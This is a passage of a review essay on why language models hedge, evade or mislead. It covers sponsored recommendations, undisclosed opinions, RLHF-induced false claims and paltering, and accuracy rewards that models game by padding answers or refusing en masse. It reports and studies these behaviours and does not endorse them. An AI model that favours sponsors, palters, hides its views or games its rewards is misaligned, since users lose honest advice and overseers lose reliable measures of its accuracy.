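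According to Choi and colleagues, earlier research found that people's use of loopholes depends on whether the request comes from a boss, an equal or a subordinate. The models showed no consistent pattern of this kind in 36 short stories. They faced no punishment and had no later rounds in which a user could learn to ask for "five pencils". Because the prompt told them to keep as much as possible, the experiments show how models reconcile two instructions, not that they have their own interest in keeping pencils.

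### Recommending what a sponsor sells

A company can give a model a conflict of interest by asking it to favour certain products. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged, but did not require, the models to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. The user then asked for a recommendation, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as an otherwise similar one.

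Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. On average, they did so in 64 percent of cases when the request suggested that the user was well off, and in 49 percent when it suggested the opposite. The next table gives examples of what the models said about sponsored products in this test and others.

| Behaviour | Examples |
|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37%, Claude 4.5 Opus 28% |
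| Described the sponsored option in more flattering terms | Grok 4.1 96%, Qwen 3 Next 66% |
| Did not disclose the sponsorship | Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, GPT-5.1 89% |
| Left out prices that made the sponsored option look bad | Qwen 3 Next, roughly a quarter |

The models rarely told outright lies about the products. Like the human senders in Alempaki and colleagues' experiments, they more often served the sponsor by leaving information out. Failing to mention a sponsorship isn't necessarily strategic, because a model might simply avoid repeating a company's instructions to its customers. The missing prices are better evidence of strategy, because leaving them out helped the sponsored option.

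If models favor sponsors by leaving out facts, users can ask for those facts. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. Adding a request for a table, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, removed the effect of sponsorship in every model. A table probably helps because an empty price column is easy to notice. This remedy did not apply to harmful sponsored products. In an earlier test of such products by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored service such as a predatory loan 71 percent of the time.

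### How buyers respond

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied receivers: 2,012 people who were choosing an e-book to keep. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top, and others talked to one of five language models.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
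|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Model listed sponsored books first, in neutral terms | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Model tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Model tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Model tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The accuracy figures count participants who noticed no bias as zero. With the warning and labels, 55.5 percent of participants chose a sponsored book, down from 61.2 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant. People evidently corrected little for a bias they had been told about. This may not have hurt them much, since the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse on average. These participants also kept their book instead of taking a dollar about as often as those whom no model had tried to persuade.

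Hiding the sales pitch made it less effective, just as hinting at a bribe is less effective when some officers miss the hint. Open persuasion won about 20 more customers in every 100 than hidden persuasion, but about eight more people in every 100 noticed a bias (22.3 against 14.6 percent). Concealment would therefore benefit the seller only if each customer who noticed led to the loss of more than about 2.7 sales, and the experiment included no penalty for being noticed.

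### Advice without a verdict

An adviser can also prefer one side without a sponsor. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, asked six models about 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first made each model choose a side. In new conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side or to help a user who already leaned towards one.

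All six models could argue either side at nearly full strength. They differed much more when helping a user think through a question. On public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies, while the other four did so in no more than a quarter of theirs.

The two models' replies looked alike, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4 percent. Muse expressed no view of its own in any of its 282 scored policy replies, so it was leaving out preferences that it stated in the forced choices. Sonnet may have given no verdict simply because it had no strong view.

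Models also criticized one side without disclosing that they had chosen the other. When a user leaned against the model's choice, 46 percent of replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16 percent when the user agreed with the model. In 85 percent of all these critical replies, the model did not present the criticism as its own view. Sonnet disclosed its view in 42 percent of its critical replies, Grok 4.6 in 1 percent and Muse in none.

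These models had no stated payoff, so their failure to give verdicts or disclose their views is not equilibrium behaviour in Crawford and Sobel's sense. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training, since every model could argue either side when asked. But they compared finished models without varying the training, so they could not show which part of it taught Muse to leave out its preferences.

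## How training on human approval changes hedging and evasion

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model on people's ratings and found that it had become evasive, because raters preferred evasive replies to harmful ones. It often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable request it could keep dodging questions for the rest of the conversation. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, the company's researchers aimed to train an assistant that would be harmless without being evasive and would explain its objections to a request. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a list of written principles, and a model, instead of people, judged which of two answers was less harmful.

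Anthropic's experience suggests that ratings alone can make a model noncommittal. Testing this properly requires comparing the same model before and after training on approval, as a few later studies have done.

### The rater as receiver

In cheap-talk terms, the model is the sender, the rater is the receiver, and the rater's action is the score. Training rewards the model for higher scores whatever the facts are, so a calibrated rater who could not check anything would learn nothing from the model's claims.

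Real ratings differ from this in important ways. Raters can check some claims, so the ratings don't reward purely cheap talk. Raters may also like a polite phrase for its own sake, so the wording can affect the payoff directly. The rater usually doesn't have to act on the advice, and the person who later does has no say in the reward. The scoring model normally stays fixed during training, so it doesn't adjust to discount exaggeration. The language model also doesn't have to anticipate anyone's response. Training makes answers that scored well more likely, and any strategy in the model's answers comes from that selection.

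How closely raters check the answers can decide what kind of answer training favours. Suppose a customer asks whether a television has an OLED screen, the model has no information about the screen, and raters give these scores out of 10:

| Answer | Rater doesn't notice the problem | Rater notices |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it does." | 10 | 0 |
| "It could well give you that kind of picture." | 8 | 4 |
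| "The listing doesn't say." | 5 | 5 |

The false "yes" has the highest average score if raters notice that it is false less than a third of the time. The honest answer scores highest if they notice more than three quarters of the time, and the vague answer scores highest in between. With these scores, training with slightly more careful raters would therefore replace false claims with vague ones, and raters would have to be much more careful for honest answers to score highest.

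### A shop assistant before and after training

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

In a simulated shop, a customer wants a product with a particular feature but can see only the prices of three options. The model acts as the shop's assistant and has a list of each product's features, which may be incomplete. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. In one, the list showed that the cheapest product had the feature. In another, it showed that the product lacked it, and in the third it didn't specify. They varied the information about the cheapest product because the customer would be happiest to hear that this one had the feature, which gives the model the most to gain from saying so.

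The models were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, trained in earlier work with RLHF to maximise users' immediate satisfaction. Another language model recorded what each reply claimed about the feature. The table gives each result for Llama-3-8b before RLHF, then after it.

| What the model's list said | Claimed the product had the feature | Said this was unknown | Claimed the product lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
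| Has the feature | 87.5% / 97.8% | 8.8% / 1.0% | 3.7% / 1.2% |
| Doesn't specify | 20.9% / 84.5% | 62.3% / 9.7% | 16.8% / 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% / 67.9% | 26.3% / 6.3% | 61.9% / 25.8% |

When the list didn't specify the feature, the original model usually admitted that it didn't know. After training, it admitted this less than a tenth of the time and usually said yes. Llama-2-7b changed similarly. Its admissions fell from 61.7 to 10.9 percent, and its positive claims rose from 22.3 to 79.1 percent.

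Because the three versions were equally common, a calibrated customer would at first put the chance that the list included the feature at 33 percent. A "yes" from the original model would raise that to 73 percent, but one from the trained model would raise it only to 39 percent. A "no" remained informative. The list confirmed it 75 percent of the time before training and 79 percent after, although the trained model said "no" much less often. As in the partition equilibrium, messages that went against the sender's interest were more credible.

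The people or programs rating the trained model were not calibrated in this sense. More than 80 percent of its replies received the highest satisfaction score, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48 percent increase. An earlier paper from the same group proposes collecting ratings in hindsight, after raters see a simulation of what follows from the advice, which would make them more like clients who find out how the fund did.

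### Measuring indifference to the truth

A model might make more false claims because training has confused it about the products, or because its claims no longer depend on what it has read. To separate these possibilities, Liang and colleagues asked the model in a separate multiple-choice question whether the product had the feature. They used the probability it assigned to "yes" as a measure of its belief, *p*. They then compared *p* with the claim the model made, *y*, which is 1 if it claimed the feature was present and 0 if it claimed the opposite. Their *Bullshit Index* is

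index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between *p* and *y*:

r = (average p when y is 1 − average p when y is 0) × √(q(1 − q)) / σ

Here q is the share of claims that are positive and σ is the standard deviation of *p*.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 that each of two products has the feature, and 0.1 that each of two others does. If it says "yes" about the first two and "no" about the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it reverses all four answers, r is −1 but the index is still 0, because a consistent liar's claims still depend on what it believes is true. If it says "yes" about one product from each pair and "no" about the other, r is 0 and the index is 1.

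After training, the index rose by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's commitment to reporting the truth declined more than its ability to recognize it. They caution that the probability of a one-word answer may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

The index is also a poor measure of vagueness because *y* can only be 0 or 1. The formula can't represent "The listing doesn't say", which was the honest answer in a third of the scenarios, so the table of claims is more useful here.

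### Fewer honest hedges, more evasive ones

One of the study's examples shows how a model can admit ignorance less often and still become vaguer. A customer said the television had to have an OLED display. Before training, Llama-2-7b replied that the information for two of the options didn't specify the panel type. After training, it said the same two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks". Both replies hedge, but the second leaves out that the panel type is unknown and encourages the customer to assume it is OLED.

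In another example, a customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The original Llama-3-8b correctly named one at $302. After training, it recommended one at $268, saying it "may meet your requirement", although its list didn't specify whether that one had a HEPA filter. It praised the vacuum for being easy to empty but left out that it was heavy and noisy.

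To see how common such replies were, the researchers had a language model look for four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, unverified claims, *weasel words* (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement) and *paltering* (using true statements to mislead). The replies came from the shop, a new set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles, and political questions. The table gives the increases they reported after RLHF.

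| Kind of language | Shop | Assistant roles | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

Approval training thus removed many honest hedges and added evasive ones. The two findings are consistent if the first judge counted a heavily qualified reply, such as "options B and C are likely to have HDR", as a claim that they do. Counting only words like "may" and "could" would not distinguish honest hedges from evasive ones.

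Paltering harmed customers more than vague qualifiers ("weasel words") did. The researchers used what people bought after talking to the model to estimate how much each kind of language lowered the value of their choices. The estimated loss from paltering rose from 0.49 before training to 0.89 after. Weasel words caused an estimated loss of 0.15 before training and had no clear effect after it. This comparison can't fully separate the effects of kinds of language that often appear in the same reply, but it gives no reason to think that vague qualifiers misled customers most.

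The evidence for the false claims is stronger than the evidence for the weasel words, because the researchers knew what the model's list contained. Identifying weasel words required judgement. Ten people judged each sampled reply, and their agreement was only 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the other kinds of language, it was between 0.11 and 0.18. The judging model was also told that words such as "might" and "could" can be signs of weasel wording, so it may have counted some honest hedges as weasel words.

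The before-and-after results also come from training two small Meta models, released in 2023 and 2024, on a single goal. A developer who also rewarded accuracy might get a different result. The study is good evidence that training for immediate approval can produce evasive language, but weaker evidence of how much current commercial training produces.

### Politics, and the cost of admitting doubt

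Liang and colleagues put political questions to five larger models and found that weasel words were the most common of the four kinds of language. On questions about political opinions, weasel words appeared in 36 percent of replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 83 percent from GPT-4o-mini. When users asked about conspiracy theories in bad faith, they appeared in 91 percent of GPT-4o-mini's replies.

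The researchers did not have versions of these five models from before RLHF, so they could not test whether approval training caused this too. It may have contributed, since a firm opinion will annoy some raters. The small Llama model did use modestly more weasel words on political questions after training. But "many people argue" can be an accurate answer when people disagree, so it is stronger evidence of evasion on questions with a well-established answer, such as those about conspiracy theories.

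A conflict of interest in the prompt had a similar effect without further training. Telling assistants to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests generally made all four kinds of misleading language more common. Weasel words rose by 13.9 percent in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives a more general reason for the loss of honest hedges. Raters tend to prefer complete, polished answers and to mark down those that admit uncertainty, so training teaches models to sound as if they know. In DeVilling's example, a commercial model stated the time in Tokyo to the minute, then admitted when challenged that it had no access to a clock.

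The shop results support this argument, but DeVilling's essay doesn't measure the effect of ratings. Language models give much less direct personal advice than people do. If raters disliked every sign of doubt, approval training should make that advice blunter too.

### Softened advice

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people who had answered the same questions online. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models avoided clear guidance, such as by hedging or making vague suggestions, in 84 percent of replies on average, compared with 21 percent for people. An earlier version of the study, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), found the phrase "might help" in 18 percent of replies across models and 37 percent of GPT-4o's.

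Models also gave softer advice than people did when the person asking was clearly at fault. The researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts where the consensus was yes. On these posts, models were indirect 57 percentage points more often than people. In one post, a man had spent almost two months asking a woman out while she avoided giving an answer. The top human commenter told him to take that as a no. A Llama model's response offered a "neutral and empathetic perspective" and described developing feelings as natural.

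The models differed widely. On the general advice questions, GPT-4o was indirect 78 points more often than people, compared with 32 points for GPT-5 and 35 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Heavy hedging is therefore avoidable in a language model.

Cheng and colleagues looked for a cause in the data that developers use to teach models which answers people prefer. In pairs of replies to 1,445 requests for advice, 58 percent of the preferred replies were indirect, compared with 54 percent of the rejected ones. In a random sample of 10,000 pairs from a dataset that Anthropic released with its first 2022 paper, the figures were 47 and 41 percent.

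These differences are statistically significant but small, and they don't by themselves explain the 63-point gap between models and people. Training can amplify a small preference if it keeps pushing a model towards whatever scores slightly better. But the models may already have been indirect before they were trained on ratings, or developers may have asked for caution in other ways.

A further experiment gives clearer evidence that preferences can control directness. The researchers used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other, without a separate scoring model. For each question, they marked as preferred the reply that matched how people had answered, whether direct or indirect. Before this training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was indirect 73 percentage points more often than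 people on the general advice questions. Afterwards, it was indirect slightly less often than people were.

However, the model did not take sides more often. When the researchers presented each side of a conflict in a separate conversation, it produced a "not in the wrong" verdict for both people in 75 percent of cases, up from 68 percent before. Making verdicts consistent evidently requires different training from making wording direct.

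*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) objects that such measures penalise a good way of disagreeing. Psychologists call language *receptive* when it shows willingness to engage with an opposing view, and hedging is one of the usual signs. The researchers had a model rewrite human comments from the same Reddit forum to make them more receptive without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 percent of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher for sycophancy than the originals.

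Two hundred people then compared the original and rewritten replies. On a seven-point scale, they rated the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher and the rewritten model replies 0.13 points higher. They also thought the person who had asked would be more likely to listen to the softer versions. A rater who prefers a hedged reply may therefore be rewarding tact. "I can see why you did it, but I think you were wrong" is tactful without being evasive, because the reader can still find the verdict. Simply telling models to be more receptive could make them more deferential, and Isley and colleagues avoided this by having the models settle on their own judgement first.

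### Hedging learned from an AI judge

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters because they are cheaper and faster. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) found that this can pass on a tendency to hedge. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images.

They took 96 of its answers and used fixed rules to change the style but not the content. For example, "there is" became "there appears to be". The rules also added an opening phrase about the visual information in the image and a sentence of filler at the end. The answer "No one is sitting on the bench. It is empty." became three sentences in which no one appeared to be sitting on it.

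| Judge | Average score, original | Average score, restyled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 |

All three judges gave the restyled answers significantly higher scores and marked slightly fewer of them as describing things that weren't in the image. The rules added hedges, an opening and filler all at once, so the test can't show how much of the increase came from the hedges.

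The researchers then examined a large training set in which GPT-4V, an older model, had rated the answers. Among answers of similar length, the preferred ones contained 2,664 hedging expressions, about 1.5 times as many as the 1,794 in the rejected ones. When the researchers instead labelled pairs by how well the image supported each answer, the two groups contained almost the same number of hedges. This suggests that the preference for hedging came from GPT-4V and not from the answers it was given to rate.

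Finally, they trained LLaVA on the judge's preferences with DPO and counted hedges in its answers to three sets of test questions. The total rose to 2.3 times its original level. On the set they had used for the restyling test, the share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 11 to 55 percent. They did not adjust the counts for answer length, so longer answers may explain part of the increase. Still, the experiment compares the same model before and after training on a known set of preferences, which is the kind of evidence that was missing for the large political models.

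Raters may reward hedges that soften an answer and penalise hedges that replace it. This would explain the apparent conflict between these results and the shop experiment, where training made a model admit uncertainty less often. "There appears to be a bench" still gives the rater an answer, whereas "The listing doesn't say" does not. The vague claim about deeper blacks and the softened advice also keep something pleasing in the reply. This explanation fits all the studies, but no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of hedge directly. Judges may also favour hedges because they make an answer harder to mark wrong, even if it is no more pleasing.

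### Written rules against vagueness

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which guides the training of Anthropic's models, describes deliberately vague or noncommittal answers as "epistemic cowardice" when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate people. Under these rules, the model should also acknowledge uncertainty when it has some. It may therefore say "I don't know" when it doesn't know, but not to avoid an argument.

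The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) description of how its models should behave, treats the problem as one of deception. Its October 2025 edition told models not to mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would change their understanding, a rule that covers paltering more clearly than vague opinions. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style.

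Both companies test whether their models follow these documents. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test, which covers the whole Model Spec. Third-party notes, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, list avoiding epistemic cowardice among the things Anthropic's test covers. Broad tests like these are useful for finding failures, but a model that is often vague could still get a high overall score if it did well on everything else.

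Outside researchers have tested a closely related rule, which requires a model to make its conclusion easy to find. It is one of several rules in *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated user put pressure on eight current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, over five messages. Suppose a manager has drafted a complaint stating as fact that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, with no evidence of intent. A model breaks the rule if it says the draft looks good and mentions the missing evidence only among minor edits.

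The most common failure was giving in to pressure, which happened in 33 percent of conversations on average. Hiding a conclusion was not among the three most common. Current models may therefore be more likely to abandon an unwelcome conclusion than to obscure it, at least when a user keeps pushing.

Telling the models to put accuracy first made all eight less likely to hide their conclusions, but they also ignored or misrepresented users' feelings more often. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, these failures rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent of the conversations designed to test for them. A third prompt asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. In the four models that received it, sycophancy fell by about half or more without making the replies colder, although Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules.

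## How penalties for wrong answers change precision

A precise answer is more likely to be wrong than a vague one, so a sender may be vague without wishing to please or mislead anyone. Whether precision is the sender's better choice depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

Suppose a quiz asks when a bridge opened. A contestant is 40 percent sure it was 1912 and 90 percent sure it was in the 1910s. A correct year earns 1 point, a correct decade earns 0.4 and "I don't know" earns nothing. The table gives the average score for each answer.

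| Penalty for a wrong answer | "1912" | "The 1910s" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.00 | −0.04 | 0 |

With no penalty, the contestant should say "1912", even though it is probably wrong. At a penalty of 0.08, the year and the decade are equally good answers. Above that, the decade is better until the penalty exceeds 3.6, when the contestant does best to say they don't know.

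More generally, suppose an answer earns g if it is right and loses c if it is wrong, and let p be the chance that it is right. Answering beats "I don't know" if pg − (1 − p)c is above zero, which means

p > c / (g + c)

With a penalty of 1, the contestant should be more than 50 percent sure before naming a year and more than 71 percent sure before naming a decade. The decade requires more confidence because a correct decade earns less than a correct year, while the penalty for a wrong answer is the same.

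The penalty also lets a listener who knows the rule take an exact answer as a sign of confidence. Without the penalty, the contestant says "1912" whether they are 40 or 90 percent sure of it. With a penalty of 1, a contestant who is 90 percent sure of the decade names a year only if they are at least 63 percent sure of the year.

### Experts who want to look well informed

Professional forecasters can lose clients over a mistake, though they don't usually lose points. In 2006 the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analysed experts who care only about seeming well informed and whose clients judge them by comparing their forecasts with what happens.

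An example shows why such an expert may not be candid. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a recession. Half of all forecasters are good, with evidence that points the right way 90 percent of the time. The other half have evidence that points the right way only 50 percent of the time. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind they are sees evidence of a recession. That evidence raises the chance of a recession to only 37 percent.

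If clients believe the forecasts, a correct one raises their estimate of the chance that the forecaster is good from 50 to 64 percent, and a wrong one lowers it to 17 percent. On average, predicting a recession would leave the estimate at 34 percent and predicting growth at 47 percent. The forecaster therefore predicts growth regardless of the evidence, and the clients learn nothing. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that experts with this motive can typically communicate only part of what they know, even though they have no stake in what their clients do.

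This forecaster has some evidence, but *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) adds senders who know nothing to Crawford and Sobel's game. These senders want to pass for informed ones, so they use only words an informed sender would use and never say "I don't know". They pick whichever word leads to the action they prefer, and would gain nothing by learning the truth.

The effect of uninformed senders depends on what they want. With a bias of 0.20, informed senders say "low" when the state is below 0.10 and "high" otherwise. If 5 percent of senders know nothing about the state and want a high action, they always say "high". This makes "high" less informative and leaves both the receiver and the informed senders worse off.

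If the ignorant senders want a low action instead, they always say "low". The receiver then responds to "low" with 0.18 instead of 0.05, because the sender may know nothing. This makes more of the informed senders willing to say "low", so the boundary rises to 0.19, and the receiver's average loss falls from 0.061 to 0.053. Ignorant senders help here much as lost messages did in the noisy channel, but they also make fine distinctions less useful. Srivastava and colleagues found that three messages are better than two only if a large enough share of senders is informed.

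Gáti and Handlan describe a central bank that is neither biased nor trying to impress anyone. The bank knows how reliable its forecasts are, but the public has to guess. Suppose a forecast points to a 2-point rise in inflation, but its reliability justifies expecting only 1 point. If the public trusts the bank too much, it might expect 1.6 points. The bank would then prefer to announce 1.25, so the public can't take its exact figures as honest. In the model, the bank can reveal its exact forecast only if the public judges its reliability correctly. Otherwise it announces a range chosen to allow for how people will misread it.

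Gáti and Handlan tested the model on the two to nine alternative statements that Federal Reserve staff draft before each policy meeting. They treated many similar drafts as a sign of precise language. The Fed was more precise when its officials used fewer words expressing uncertainty in meetings. It responded less to its reputation than the model predicts, though that result varied with the statistical method. The data therefore support uncertainty more strongly than fear of being misread as a cause of imprecise statements.

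### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. If a correct answer earns 1 point and any other response earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure, and developers who train for high scores will end up with a model that guesses.

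"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used tests. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. The paper also reports asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, but only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The true date is in autumn, but on a test that accepts only the exact day, "sometime in autumn" would score no better than a wrong date.

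Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. By the formula above, a model should then answer only if its confidence exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50 percent and 9 points at 90 percent. They want these penalties added to existing tests, because a few new tests of honesty could not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

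The argument makes clear which behaviour the tests reward, but not how much of the guessing they cause. Training on human approval can also discourage admissions of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues show that some errors arise earlier, when a model learns to imitate text. They expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once.

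AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise mistakes. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, when the test appeared, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version's main score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining. A score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones, so a model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure.

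Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The rest are partial answers and refusals. It lists the lowest rates as 4 percent for both Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium effort setting, and Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 8 percent for LFM3-1.7B.

A model can have a high rate and still score well. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79 percent of answers correct and a main score of 67, which implies that about 12 percent were wrong. Those wrong answers account for more than half of the questions it failed to get right, but there were few such questions. The rate also excludes correct guesses, so it can't show whether a model guessed more than the scoring rule justifies. Still, the low rates of the two Gemini models suggest that leading models don't have to guess often.

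### When accuracy is the training reward

Developers can also build the penalty into training. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with five published methods for making models more factual. The only significant gains in accuracy were a small one and one that came from one-word answers. But a model can score well on the rewards in several ways without knowing more.

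One option is to say very little. The reward in the FAITH method accepts an answer if the reference answer contains it, which favors short answers, and the training examples were also short. When asked for a biography, the trained model made 0.6 checkable claims on average, compared with 27.6 for the original model. The average share of claims supported by evidence rose only from 35 to 37 percent. The trained model was also less cautious, never declining to answer on a set of difficult factual questions where the original model declined 81 percent of the time.

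A model can also respond to penalties by refusing to answer. The KnowRL method gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a mistake. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is more than the 1 point for declining only when p is above two thirds. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced the method in its original setting, every run that used the published learning rate or skipped a preliminary stage of training collapsed into refusals. The checkpoint KnowRL's developers released also declined most of the difficult questions. Its reported score rose largely because the calculation left out the questions it declined.

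A third is to add safe statements. The main part of the reward in a method called FactGRPO is

S / (1 + T)

where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that evidence supports. Another true claim always raises this, even if it has nothing to do with the question. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 12 scores 0.69, and ten irrelevant truths would raise that to 0.83. Amatya and colleagues found that the reward did rise with the number of such claims. About 36 percent of the trained model's biographies contained them, but no other method that produced long answers had a lower share. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that this reward made padding more common.

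*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, has more direct evidence. When the reward was only the share of supported claims, training raised that share by 24.7 percentage points, but the model's answers won only 43.5 percent of head-to-head comparisons. With another version of the reward, they won 36.9 percent, and the researchers found that the model had inflated its score by stating general truths that were less relevant to the question. Adding a judge of relevance reduced the problem. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) similarly proposes requiring each part of an answer to be necessary as well as correct.

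These experiments give fairly good evidence that accuracy rewards can remove useful detail or make it hard to find. The evidence about words such as "probably" is weaker, because none of the rewards gave extra credit for using them. Amatya and colleagues also ran each training method only once, on a small model and with less computation than the original studies, so a larger model might respond differently.

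### Giving the part that the model knows

A model that is unsure of a detail can often say something less specific. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard falsely said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) points out that the claim would have been true without the words "very first".

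Their method makes such changes after a model has written an answer. The model splits the answer into separate claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and keeps the most specific one that meets the threshold. It then turns the results back into ordinary prose. Across five models, this lost less information at the same error rate than deleting the doubtful claims, and it improved one standard measure of that trade-off by up to 36 percent.

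Training can also teach a model to do this directly. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked models 20 times for each date and place of famous people's births and deaths. If at least 16 answers agreed on the year but not on the day, the researchers trained the model to give just the year. If the answers had too little in common, they trained it to say "I don't know".

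The researchers scored the results with a rule similar to the one in the quiz. Each correct answer earns credit, on a logarithmic scale, for how far it narrows down a period of 1,000 years. A correct day earns 1 point, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. Naming only the millennium earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 1 point. The table gives average scores for dates, multiplied by 100. For the middle column, the researchers chose the single level of precision, such as the year, that gave the best result when every more precise date was shortened to it.

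| Model | Original answers | Best single level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

The original models' answers often contained more correct information than their scores suggest. Only 38 percent of Ministral's original dates were correct, but 75 percent had the right year. After training, two of the four models clearly did better than they could have with any single level of precision, so they had learned to be more exact about some people than about others. On other kinds of questions, all four were more likely to become less specific when the original model had been less confident.

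This sometimes made Gemma's answers worse. In a comparison of correctness and detail on some of those other questions, the original model's answer was better than the trained model's 1,103 times. In 916 of these cases, the original model had declined to answer and the trained one answered wrongly. The method also trains a model to repeat whatever its own answers agree on, even if that is false.

### Rules that make a hedge informative

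Partial credit works only if it depends on how informative the answer is. Ellinger and Groh also used a simpler rule that ranked any correct answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a mistake. Under that rule, generic answers such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model, both before and after training. Such answers are almost never wrong, but the question usually implies them. Under the logarithmic rule, the equivalent answer about a date would earn no credit.

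Similar reasoning applies to a hedge such as "probably 1912". Suppose a plain "1912" scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, while "I don't know" scores 0.

| How the grader treats "probably 1912" | Score if right | Score if wrong | When hedging is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the hedge | 1 | −1 | Never better than a plain answer |
| Excuses hedged mistakes | 1 | 0 | Whenever the sender is at all unsure |
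| Reduces both the reward and the penalty | 0.6 | −0.2 | When the sender is between 25 and 67 percent sure |

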